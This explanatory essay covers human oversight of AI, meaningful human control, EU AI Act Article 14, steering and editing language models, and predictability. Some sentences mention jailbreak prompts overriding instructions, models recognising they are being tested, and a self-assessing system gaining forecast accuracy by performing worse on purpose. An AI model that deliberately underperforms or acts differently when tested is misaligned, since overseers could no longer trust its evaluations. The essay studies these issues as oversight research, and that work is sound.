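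Herrmann's example is the emergency brake assistant in trucks. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant briefly, after which it comes back on by itself and signals that it is on. Suspension differs from an emergency stop, which ends the process and may require an awkward restart, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. If drivers press the button at every slip road, that is a reason to reconfigure the assistant.

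Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they demand. In the loan case, the easiest would be to put a refusal on hold until new information arrives. Changing the decision takes more effort, and altering the data or threshold for that one applicant and anticipating the result takes still more. The three highest levels are experiments to see how the system reacts, changes for certain types of future case, and changes whose side effects spread to other decisions. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of planning, not from observation.

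He calls explainability indispensable, because people can intervene only if they can tell whether an intervention is possible and useful, where to apply it and what it will do. He anticipates the objection that a driver need not understand a parking algorithm to take the wheel, and replies that she should still know whether the car has misread its sensor data or has a dirty camera. That reply works for more demanding interventions, such as changing a threshold, which won't help if the problem is a dirty camera. It is less convincing for the simplest ones, since a driver who sees children approaching can pause the parking without any explanation of how the algorithm works.

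The proposal has no direct experimental support yet. Individual features exist, such as the party mode on a heating system, but Herrmann knows of no complete interface of this kind, and unforeseen exceptions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. He also thinks an interface alone would not be enough, because many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation backs them.

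### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

An officer may have all the controls she needs and still use them without understanding what she is doing. The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from a similar worry about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013 and that it still has no universally accepted definition.

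Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account discussed here in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person might only press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. From this theory they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control of machines, which they call tracking and tracing.

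**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Whether it does so depends on how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very successfully by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the background rather than the animal. A faithful explanation that highlighted the snow would expose this failure but not correct it.

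The loan formula has a similar weakness because it tracks the applicant's file, which is not always accurate. Her score would have been 56 whether or not she had missed a payment, because of the wrong entry in her file. One such error does not settle whether the system as a whole meets the condition, which allows for a reasonable threshold of reliability.

The reasons need not be the operator's. A self-driving car that obeys the speed limit against its passenger's wishes may be tracking the reasons of legislators. The reasons also need not be good ones. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon can still be under meaningful human control, and the commander is culpable. Designers can also improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings, such as by giving automated cars a separate lane if they cannot deal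 safely with cyclists. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have since worked on turning this condition into design requirements for cars that switch between human and automated driving.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position both to understand what it can do and to recognize that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither group meets both conditions, so there is a responsibility gap.

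Tracing in this sense requires somebody who understands the system and feels answerable for it, so a complete log of every input and model version would not be enough. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) connect people and records more closely, arguing that meaningful human control relies on audit mechanisms that lead from an event back to the responsible person. Such mechanisms help after an accident, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want somebody who is able and motivated to prevent it.

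Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require anyone to direct the system while it works, because they think people can exercise control from a distance through good design and planning. They therefore disagree in principle with some critics of autonomous weapons, who insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that military commanders currently understand such weapons well enough to control them this way. Methnani and colleagues emphasize intervention during operation more and recommend *variable autonomy*, in which a user can take over or hand back control of some or all parts of a system. Directability can therefore support meaningful human control, but a system can have either one without the other.

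### Four conditions for effective oversight

While tracing can be satisfied by a designer who has long since gone home, a bank also needs to know whether the officer on duty can do her job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. On their definition, a person's oversight is effective if and only if that person has all of the following:

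- **Causal power:** the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not provide it, nor does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default.
- **Epistemic access:** enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Someone who supervises a fleet of driverless cars may lose it because the work is so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
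- **Fitting intentions:** a genuine aim to reduce risks, with due regard to other interests. A manager who must both invite the strongest candidates and correct unfair rankings may find that the two duties conflict.

Sterz and colleagues equate the first three with moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also means well. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context.

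They classify explanations, what-if analyses and logs as ways to improve epistemic access, and do not link them to any of the other conditions. An officer who understands exactly why the applicant scored 56 may still lack the authority to reverse the refusal, be too tired to check it, or have a bonus that depends on clearing the queue.

In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Designers also have some influence on intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

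### The abilities listed in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its fourth paragraph lists five abilities the overseers should have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table pairs these abilities with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues assign to them, using the text the European Parliament approved in 2024, and adds what an explanation could contribute.

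| Article 14(4) | Ability | Condition | Can an explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | Epistemic access | In part; overseers also need test results and live information |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Epistemic access and self-control | No; it can carry a warning but cannot keep anyone alert |
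| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Largely, if it is faithful and the overseer understands it |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | No; it can only inform the decision |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Causal power and self-control | No |

Explanation therefore contributes mainly to (a) and (c). Little in the article corresponds directly to fitting intentions, although Sterz and colleagues note that the Act's penalties give people an incentive to comply. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

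Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for mixing concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limitations. They also point out that it mentions the system's output but never its input. This omission matters in the loan case, where an officer could interpret the score of 56 correctly, as Article 14(4)(c) requires, and still not notice that the missed payment belonged to somebody else.

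### False security

After analysing 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms, Ben Green objected in 2022 that rules of this kind can give false security. As Sterz and colleagues present his objection, there is little evidence that people can reliably combine their judgement with a system's to make better decisions than either would alone. People accept wrong outputs because the system is usually right, and override correct ones because they trust themselves too much. Training people and showing them the system's confidence has helped only sometimes. An overseer who cannot catch errors may do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. For example, because an officer signs every refusal, a bank might adopt a scoring system that it would otherwise have rejected.

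Sterz and colleagues reply partly that human operators did identify the errors of automated systems in some studies, and that better design can help. In one method, the system proposes a set of answers with at least a chosen probability, say 95%, of containing the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the system adopts it automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate, but it did so by limiting the overseer's causal power. The person cannot choose the correct answer when the set omits it, which at 95% may happen in up to one in 20 cases.

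Their other reply, a conceptual one, is that it would be premature to dismiss oversight before establishing what makes it effective. An officer who signs refusals without the time, knowledge or authority to question them does not meet their definition of effective oversight. Green's objection is therefore not an argument against every form of oversight. But this reply leaves open whether many real overseers meet the four conditions, and a bank could easily claim on paper that its own do.

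Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do it. The four conditions are compatible with this requirement and indicate what to test. For example, a bank could slip files with known errors into the queue and count how many of the resulting refusals its officers stop.

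## Whether interpreting a model's internals gives control over it

The officers and operators discussed so far control systems through buttons, settings and prompts. An engineer can also try to change a system's internals. This is easy with the loan formula, where anyone who thinks it counts missed payments too heavily can replace the 8 with a 4. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal parts compute, has raised hopes of doing the same with language models. If researchers could find where and how a model represents something, they would know what to change.

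### How a steering vector works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token's state is a list of thousands of numbers, known as its activations. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, so shifting the activations in that direction should make the concept more prominent in what the model writes. To make a model talk about baseball, for example, an engineer would:

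1. run texts about baseball and other texts through the model, and record the activations at one chosen layer;
2. average the activations for each set and subtract the second average from the first, which gives a direction w (usually rescaled to length 1);
3. add a multiple of w to the activations at that layer while the model answers a new request, so that h becomes h′ = h + αw;
4. let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the answer with the one the model gives without the addition.

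The direction w is the *steering vector*, and α sets its strength. Suppose a state had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for baseball texts and (1, 2) for others. The difference is (4, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives w = (1, 0). If a question about soup produces the state (1, 3), an α of 4 changes it to (5, 3), and the later layers receive a state that resembles one from a baseball text. The engineer can also use w as a detector, without changing the state. The dot product h·w measures how far a state h extends in the direction of w, and it is 1 for the original soup state.

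Any large enough disturbance to a model's activations will change what it writes, so a changed answer after pushing them along w does not show that w was the right direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that separates one output language from another, controls for this by pushing the activations equally far in random directions. It also tests whether the model needs the direction by removing the information that the activations carry along it.

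### Sparse autoencoders as a source of directions

This recipe works only if someone has already thought of the concept and can supply examples. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that finds candidate directions without labelled examples. Its encoder converts a state x into a much longer list z of *feature* activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder is trained to rebuild x from z. Each feature f has its own direction d_f in the decoder. If f is active mostly on texts about baseball, d_f is a candidate for a baseball steering vector. Usually another language model labels each feature from the texts that activate it.

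Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steer by clamping. They fix one feature's activation at a chosen value α, let the decoder rebuild the state, and add back the part of x that the SAE had failed to reproduce. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels out:

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

Clamping is therefore another way to add a multiple of a direction. The SAE contributes a large catalogue of candidate directions. An engineer can use the catalogue for control only if its labels describe what adding each direction does, as well as the texts on which its feature is active.

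### Locating a fact and editing it

Unlike steering, editing changes a model's weights (its trained parameters), for example to replace an outdated fact. It seems natural to first find where the model stores the fact. Causal tracing, a method Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, does this in three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, researchers add random noise to the model's representation of the building's name, and the probability falls to 0.001. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the internal states from the first run at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact they attribute to those layers.

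Meng and colleagues used average tracing results to choose a layer for ROME, an editing method that rewrites one layer's weights so that the model gives a new answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing a particular fact shows which layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and used ROME at nine different layers to replace each fact with a falsehood.

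Edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's success score averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

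The loan formula shows how this can happen. The 8-point penalty brought the applicant's score down to 56, and halving the penalty would raise the score to 60. So would increasing the constant from 40 to 44, although nobody would call the constant the reason for her refusal. Hase and colleagues suggest that, similarly, many layers of a language model could store a fact, and an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They conclude that where a model carries a fact and where to change it are different questions, not that causal tracing is wrong.

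Tracing can also be imprecise. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Hase and colleagues tested simple facts in GPT-J and GPT2-XL, both tiny by 2026 standards, and warn that larger models may behave differently.

### AxBench: prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared interpretability methods with the ordinary ways of controlling a model. It used lists of 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, small open models from Google. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not, including hard cases that used a related word in another sense. In the steering task, the model had to respond to ordinary instructions while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

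A language model marked each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks and is zero if any mark is zero, so a method cannot score well by making the model just repeat "bridge". The detection score is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it.

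| Method | What it does | Detection (0.5 = chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
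| Difference in means | Subtracts averages, as in the recipe above | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with selection | Picks the feature that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a direction to classify | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best method for steering, although three interpretability methods scored slightly higher at detection. The linear probe was among the best detectors but nearly useless for steering. Selecting SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at one layer (0.633 against 0.698), but on the larger model prompting reached about 1.07 while ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and 0.40 at the two layers tested.

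The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. Their automatic labels tend to describe particular words rather than abstract ideas, so the labels may account for part of the failure. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that developers trained these models to follow prompts. That helps explain why prompting did better, but it doesn't give someone who only wants control a reason to choose another method.

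### Better steering methods and their side effects

SAEs work better for steering when researchers choose features by their effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that reflect the model's input from features that influence its output, and finds that the second kind steer much more effectively. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange had given their posts. For several of the network's sites, steering then roughly matched AxBench's LoRA score but remained below prompting.

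*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, a method that trains a steering vector so that adding it makes answers with a concept more likely, and removing it makes answers without the concept more likely. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. When used to suppress a concept, it also withstood jailbreak prompts that overrode written instructions, an advantage that AxBench's scores could not show. A user can write a prompt that overrides an instruction, but has no direct access to a vector that the operator adds to the model's activations.

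The broadest later comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to steering. It tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models, using 15 measures that include knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. No activation-steering method made the models express the concepts better than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall. One of the strongest raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 on the 9B model, but caused an average normalised decline of 0.12 on the other measures. Engineers can adjust a steering vector's strength continuously, which they cannot do with a prompt, but in these tests increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the damage.

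Steering can also reduce the abilities of larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method for steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 points. The method was supposed to correct only dishonest states, but it misclassified neutral states as dishonest and altered those as well. The same method largely preserved the model's abilities when used to steer it towards compassion.

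Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected a set of 67, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict such asymmetries. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

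Knowledge of the internals was more useful for forecasting. Ong and colleagues used runs without steering to learn how a change at one layer spreads to later ones, and combined this with a detector for each behaviour. They correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the behaviour for 68% to 78% of the major side effects they flagged. An engineer could use such a forecast to reject a harmful intervention before trying it.

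### Detecting, explaining and changing

AxBench's linear probe could detect a concept but hardly steer it. To see how this can happen, suppose two numbers in a model's state both rise whenever the text is about baseball, but the later layers use only the second. A probe can detect the concept perfectly from the first number, but adding to that number doesn't change the model's output. The cart without an accelerator had the same problem, because a position sensor could reveal its speed but nobody could change it.

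*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best causes it. Across four models, the cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20, so the two directions were roughly 80 degrees apart. Other results vary with the concept. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a probe could read from Gemma's activations whether an earlier gain or loss was final or only on paper, but steering along that direction did not reliably change the model's risk-taking. In three models, *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found clear directions for empathy, but steering along them gave at most partial control. It notes that a direction for positive or negative sentiment had worked under the same kind of intervention.

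The gap between detecting a concept and steering it can sometimes be narrowed with little loss of detection accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) argues that a direction's effect depends on the context and on how the rest of the model processes it, so a badly aligned direction can even suppress its own concept. Restricting probes to directions with a large capacity to affect the output raised median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy by 3%.

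To explain a behaviour, researchers must show that the model uses the information they have detected, not only that the information is there. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one test, in which researchers find a direction with a probe, delete it from the activations and measure how much the model's performance drops. Changing a behaviour does not require explaining it, since people can do so by prompting the model, without any account of its internals. Even a reliable steering vector is only what *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a control handle. Steering a model towards politeness does not by itself show that the model has a politeness variable that it normally uses.

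A failed intervention can be just as hard to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set out to test whether an answer that a probe could read from a model's activations also controlled what the model wrote. The steering setup failed a check the researchers had chosen in advance, so they drew no causal conclusion either way.

### Intervention as a test of an explanation

The best argument for interpretability in this area concerns evidence more than control. If a feature is active on baseball texts, it may represent baseball, or it may respond to something else that accompanies baseball in one dataset. Observing more of the same data cannot settle which, but an intervention can help, because the two explanations predict different results when a researcher turns the feature up and asks the model for a recipe.

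Jørgensen and Hansen's results support this argument. They matched features to labels by observation, then screened out features with little effect on the output. Steering worked almost as well without the screening, so labels derived from observation alone predicted what the features would cause. This surprised them, because correlation does not guarantee causation. They call feature steering "controlled damage", too harmful for most products but useful for checking an explanation.

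*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives the main counterexample. Earlier researchers had used a probe to pick out 16 of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These were the heads where the probe best separated true answers from false ones, and adding a direction at them made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and found that the edit worked much worse at random heads. By itself, this result suggested that truthfulness was located in the chosen 16.

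They then replaced the added directions with edits optimised to produce truthful answers. Edits at the 16 heads worked about as well as tuning the full model, but edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. Five of 24 randomly picked heads were equally effective when edited alone, and the probe had selected none of those five. A successful edit showed that changing a component could change the behaviour, as changing the constant in the loan formula could, but not that the behaviour normally depended on that component.

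This is a strong objection to claims about location, but some interventions can still provide evidence. An optimiser that searches for any edit that yields truthful answers will often find one, so its success reveals little about the head it edited. An SAE's directions come from training it to reconstruct activations, which is a different task, and the researcher commits to a label for a direction before testing it. The researcher therefore has less room to force the expected result, but can still choose the steering strength that works best. The explanation is better supported if deleting the feature removes the behaviour, if the effect carries over to new kinds of text, and if comparable edits elsewhere fail.

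### How interpretability researchers have revised their aims

Some of the field's leading researchers have lowered their expectations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and that the team would deprioritize fundamental SAE research. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they admit that they were initially wrong to believe promising results, and that the improvements kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

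Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems with measurable results. It advises researchers to start with prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and to design new methods only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

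*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the change. It argues that when interpretability has to compete with black-box methods on practical tasks, work survives because it improves the score rather than because it produces understanding. The objection has some force against benchmarks such as AxBench, where a method could reveal a great deal about a model and still do worse than prompting. But SAEs have also done badly on a test of understanding alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data, yet recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

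## Predictability: anticipating what a system will do

An engineer who cannot change a model's behavior may still be able to predict it, and can then avoid using the model on cases it would get wrong.

### The ISO/IEC definition

ISO/IEC 22989 defines predictability as a property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output", in the wording reproduced in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* The committee adapted it from an earlier privacy definition, which concerned assumptions about personal data and how a system processes them. The standard also calls a system's primary output a "prediction", whether or not it concerns the future. A credit score is a prediction in this sense, and it is predictable if people can reliably work it out beforehand.

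How accurately people can predict a system's output depends on what they know. In the loan case, an officer who has the formula and the applicant's file can compute the score of 56 in advance. If the applicant had the same formula but did not know that her file wrongly recorded a missed payment, she would compute 40 + 24 = 64 and expect approval. She would be wrong despite having a complete and faithful global explanation of the system, because the formula does not include the data in her file.

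*Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence*, a technical report from ISO/IEC (2020), describes predictability as people's ability to infer a system's next actions in a given environment. It suggests measuring a robot's predictability by asking participants to predict what it will do, timing their reactions to it, or recording how long they watch it, on the assumption that people watch an unpredictable robot more. The last measure seems the weakest, since people may also watch a robot because it interests them. The report adds that testing a system under many combinations of conditions tells users what to expect. Such tests can go out of date if the system keeps learning after release.

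### Outputs and outcomes

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators" of AI systems and their surroundings. A validity indicator is a measurable result, such as whether an answer is correct or a journey is safe. The paper's paraphrase of the ISO/IEC definition replaces "output" with "outcome", which greatly changes which systems count as predictable.

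Most people can't predict what a calculator will display for 48,317 × 9,206, but they can confidently predict that the answer will be right. Generative systems can be predictable in the same way. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a company asks a language model for a marketing speech and hopes that the text will be original, even surprising. The company doesn't want to predict the words, but it does want to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade the audience to buy the product.

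Outcomes are often easier to predict than the individual actions that lead to them, because they depend less on detail. Zhou and colleagues distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which more information or better methods could reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness. A self-driving car's steering and braking depend on the movements of pedestrians and other vehicles, and nobody can forecast all of those. But many sequences of steering and braking end in a safe arrival, so a passenger may be able to predict the arrival without predicting each maneuver. Some randomness remains, since another driver could still swerve into the car.

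An indicator chosen because it is easy to predict may leave out something important. For example, a car might predictably arrive safely but take a winding road that makes its passenger sick. Zhou and colleagues therefore want the indicator to combine all the benefits and drawbacks that people care about, which is difficult for a system with many uses.

Predicting outcomes is also not enough for everyone. A passenger deciding whether to get into a car can manage with a forecast of the outcome, but a cyclist at a junction needs to know whether the car is about to turn. Knowing that 99% of its journeys end safely does not help her. ISO/IEC's technical report says that people need to be able to predict a system's behaviour when their safety depends on interacting with it, as when someone works next to a robot.

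Predictable outputs do not guarantee predictable outcomes either. Suppose a system is meant to sort customers' complaints among five departments but sends every one to department 4. Anyone can predict its output and explain it in a sentence. But to predict when it will be right, they would have to know which complaints belong in department 4, which is the problem the system was supposed to solve. An earlier version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses this kind of classifier to show that a simple and very explainable system can have failures that are hard to predict.

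### The formal definition

Zhou and colleagues define a system's *unpredictability*, Q, as the error that remains when the best available predictor has done its work:

Q(p, E, F) = min over p̂ in F of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

Here i is a single task, such as one journey, s is the system and u is the user. E describes how often each combination of task, system and user occurs. V is the validity of the result, p gives the true probabilities of its possible values, and v is the value that actually occurs. A predictor p̂ gives a probability for each possible value, and S scores this forecast against v, with lower scores for better forecasts. Q is the average score of the best predictor in the family F, whose predictors may be limited in the data, computing power or number of features they can use.

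S must be a *proper scoring rule*, which means that predictors get the best average score by stating the true probabilities rather than exaggerating their confidence. One such rule is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

Because the definition includes F, a system is predictable only relative to someone's methods and information. The choice of F can have practical consequences. For example, Zhou and colleagues think legal liability depends on whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the system's designers could not.

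To illustrate the definition, they imagine six self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys but fail on different ones. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is, so a simple statistical model with one feature can predict each of them well. Success for cars C and D depends on both features, so a predictor needs to know both. No simple model based on these two features can capture the failures of E and F, which may have no pattern at all. The six cars rank equally on average success rate, but a cautious passenger would have good reason to prefer A or B.

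### Two cars that succeed 60% of the time

For example, two cars might each succeed on 60% of journeys. The fog car fails whenever there is fog, which affects 40% of journeys, and never otherwise. The random car has a 40% chance of failing on any journey, whatever the conditions.

Someone who knows about the fog can forecast a success probability of 1 for the fog car on clear days and 0 on foggy ones. These forecasts are always right, so their Brier score is 0.

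For the random car, no information about the journey helps, so a predictor can only state the same probability q every time. The average score is

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

The last term is zero when q = 0.6, which gives the lowest possible score, 0.24. Someone who always forecast success with certainty would score 0.4. Someone who hadn't noticed the connection with fog would also score 0.24 at best on the fog car, because it would look exactly like the random car to them.

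A passenger who takes the fog car only on clear days will always arrive safely, but no choice of journeys makes the random car safer. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a system will predictably succeed its *validity envelope*. A system that fails often can still be useful if people know its envelope and stay inside it.

A system that always fails also gets a perfect Brier score, so predictability alone does not make a system good. A high failure rate can make a random system look more predictable. If a system succeeds at random with probability p, the best possible score is p(1 − p). This is 0.24 for the random car and 0.16 for a system that sends each complaint to one of the five departments at random and is right 20% of the time. A Brier score is therefore most informative when compared with p(1 − p), the score of someone who knows only the average success rate.

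The share of correct forecasts is also a poor measure of predictability. Zhou and colleagues define predictability in one example as the probability that the best predictor correctly anticipates whether the system will be right, and they give the random complaint sorter a value of 0.20. By that definition, the value should be at least 0.80, because someone who always forecasts failure will be right 80% of the time. That person still couldn't tell which complaints the system will sort correctly.

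### Assessor models

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether another system will succeed. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes it as a mapping from a profile of the system and a description of the task to the probability of each possible score. To build one for the fog car, an engineer would:

1. collect past journeys, with their conditions and whether each one succeeded;
2. train a model on some of these records to estimate the probability of success from the conditions;
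3. test it on the remaining journeys, for example with the Brier score;
4. choose a threshold, and keep the car in the garage when the estimate falls below it.

The assessor never has to predict what the car will do on the way. It can also use information the car lacks, such as whether a better car failed on the same road.

Some assessors can predict well from only a few features. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents navigated simulated environments to find rewards, Zhou and colleagues report that forecasting each agent's success from the average for all agents gave a Brier score of 0.248, and using each agent's own average gave 0.176. An assessor that also used the reward's size, distance and position scored 0.154, almost as good as one that used every feature (0.148). Some of the more accurate agents were much less predictable than weaker ones, so a user who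 cared more about avoiding surprises than about accuracy might reasonably have chosen a weaker agent.

In 2022, researchers trained an assessor to predict when four versions of GPT-3 would succeed at converting messy data into a standard format. Rejecting tasks to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the share of attempted tasks answered correctly from 55.2% to 69.2%. The models' own confidence predicted success slightly better, but obtaining it required running the models first. A system that assesses itself also has two goals that can conflict, since it could make its forecasts more accurate by performing worse.

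Researchers have more recently looked for better features. Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe framework rates each task on 18 scales according to how much reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and so on it demands. An assessor trained on these ratings predicted the success of 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, even for unfamiliar kinds of task. For example, when it gave models a 70% chance of answering correctly, they did so about 70% of the time.

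On HCAST, a set of software and cybersecurity tasks, researchers could predict an agent's chance of success well from a single feature, the time the task takes a human expert. Zhou and colleagues explain this by the risk of failure at each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 100-step task only about 37%.

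Other predictors use the model's activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or coding problem before it had written anything. Sending each problem to the model most likely to solve it matched the accuracy of a high-compute approach at 70% lower cost, but in some cases the probes were too unreliable for this to work well. Difficulty for the models differed systematically from difficulty for people, and it changed with how the models generated their answers. Human difficulty ratings can still be good predictors on average, as the HCAST results suggest, but a probe can detect weaknesses specific to one model.

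Asking a model how good it is at a task works less well. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had language models estimate the probability of various outcomes without any training examples. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were relatively unreliable predictors of success, and their individual estimates were poorly calibrated. But the models were more accurate when their estimates were more extreme, so a user could often improve accuracy by ignoring the estimates in the middle. Models that were good at estimating one fact about people were often not good at estimating another, so a bank that used a language model to estimate the risk of default would have to test it on defaults.

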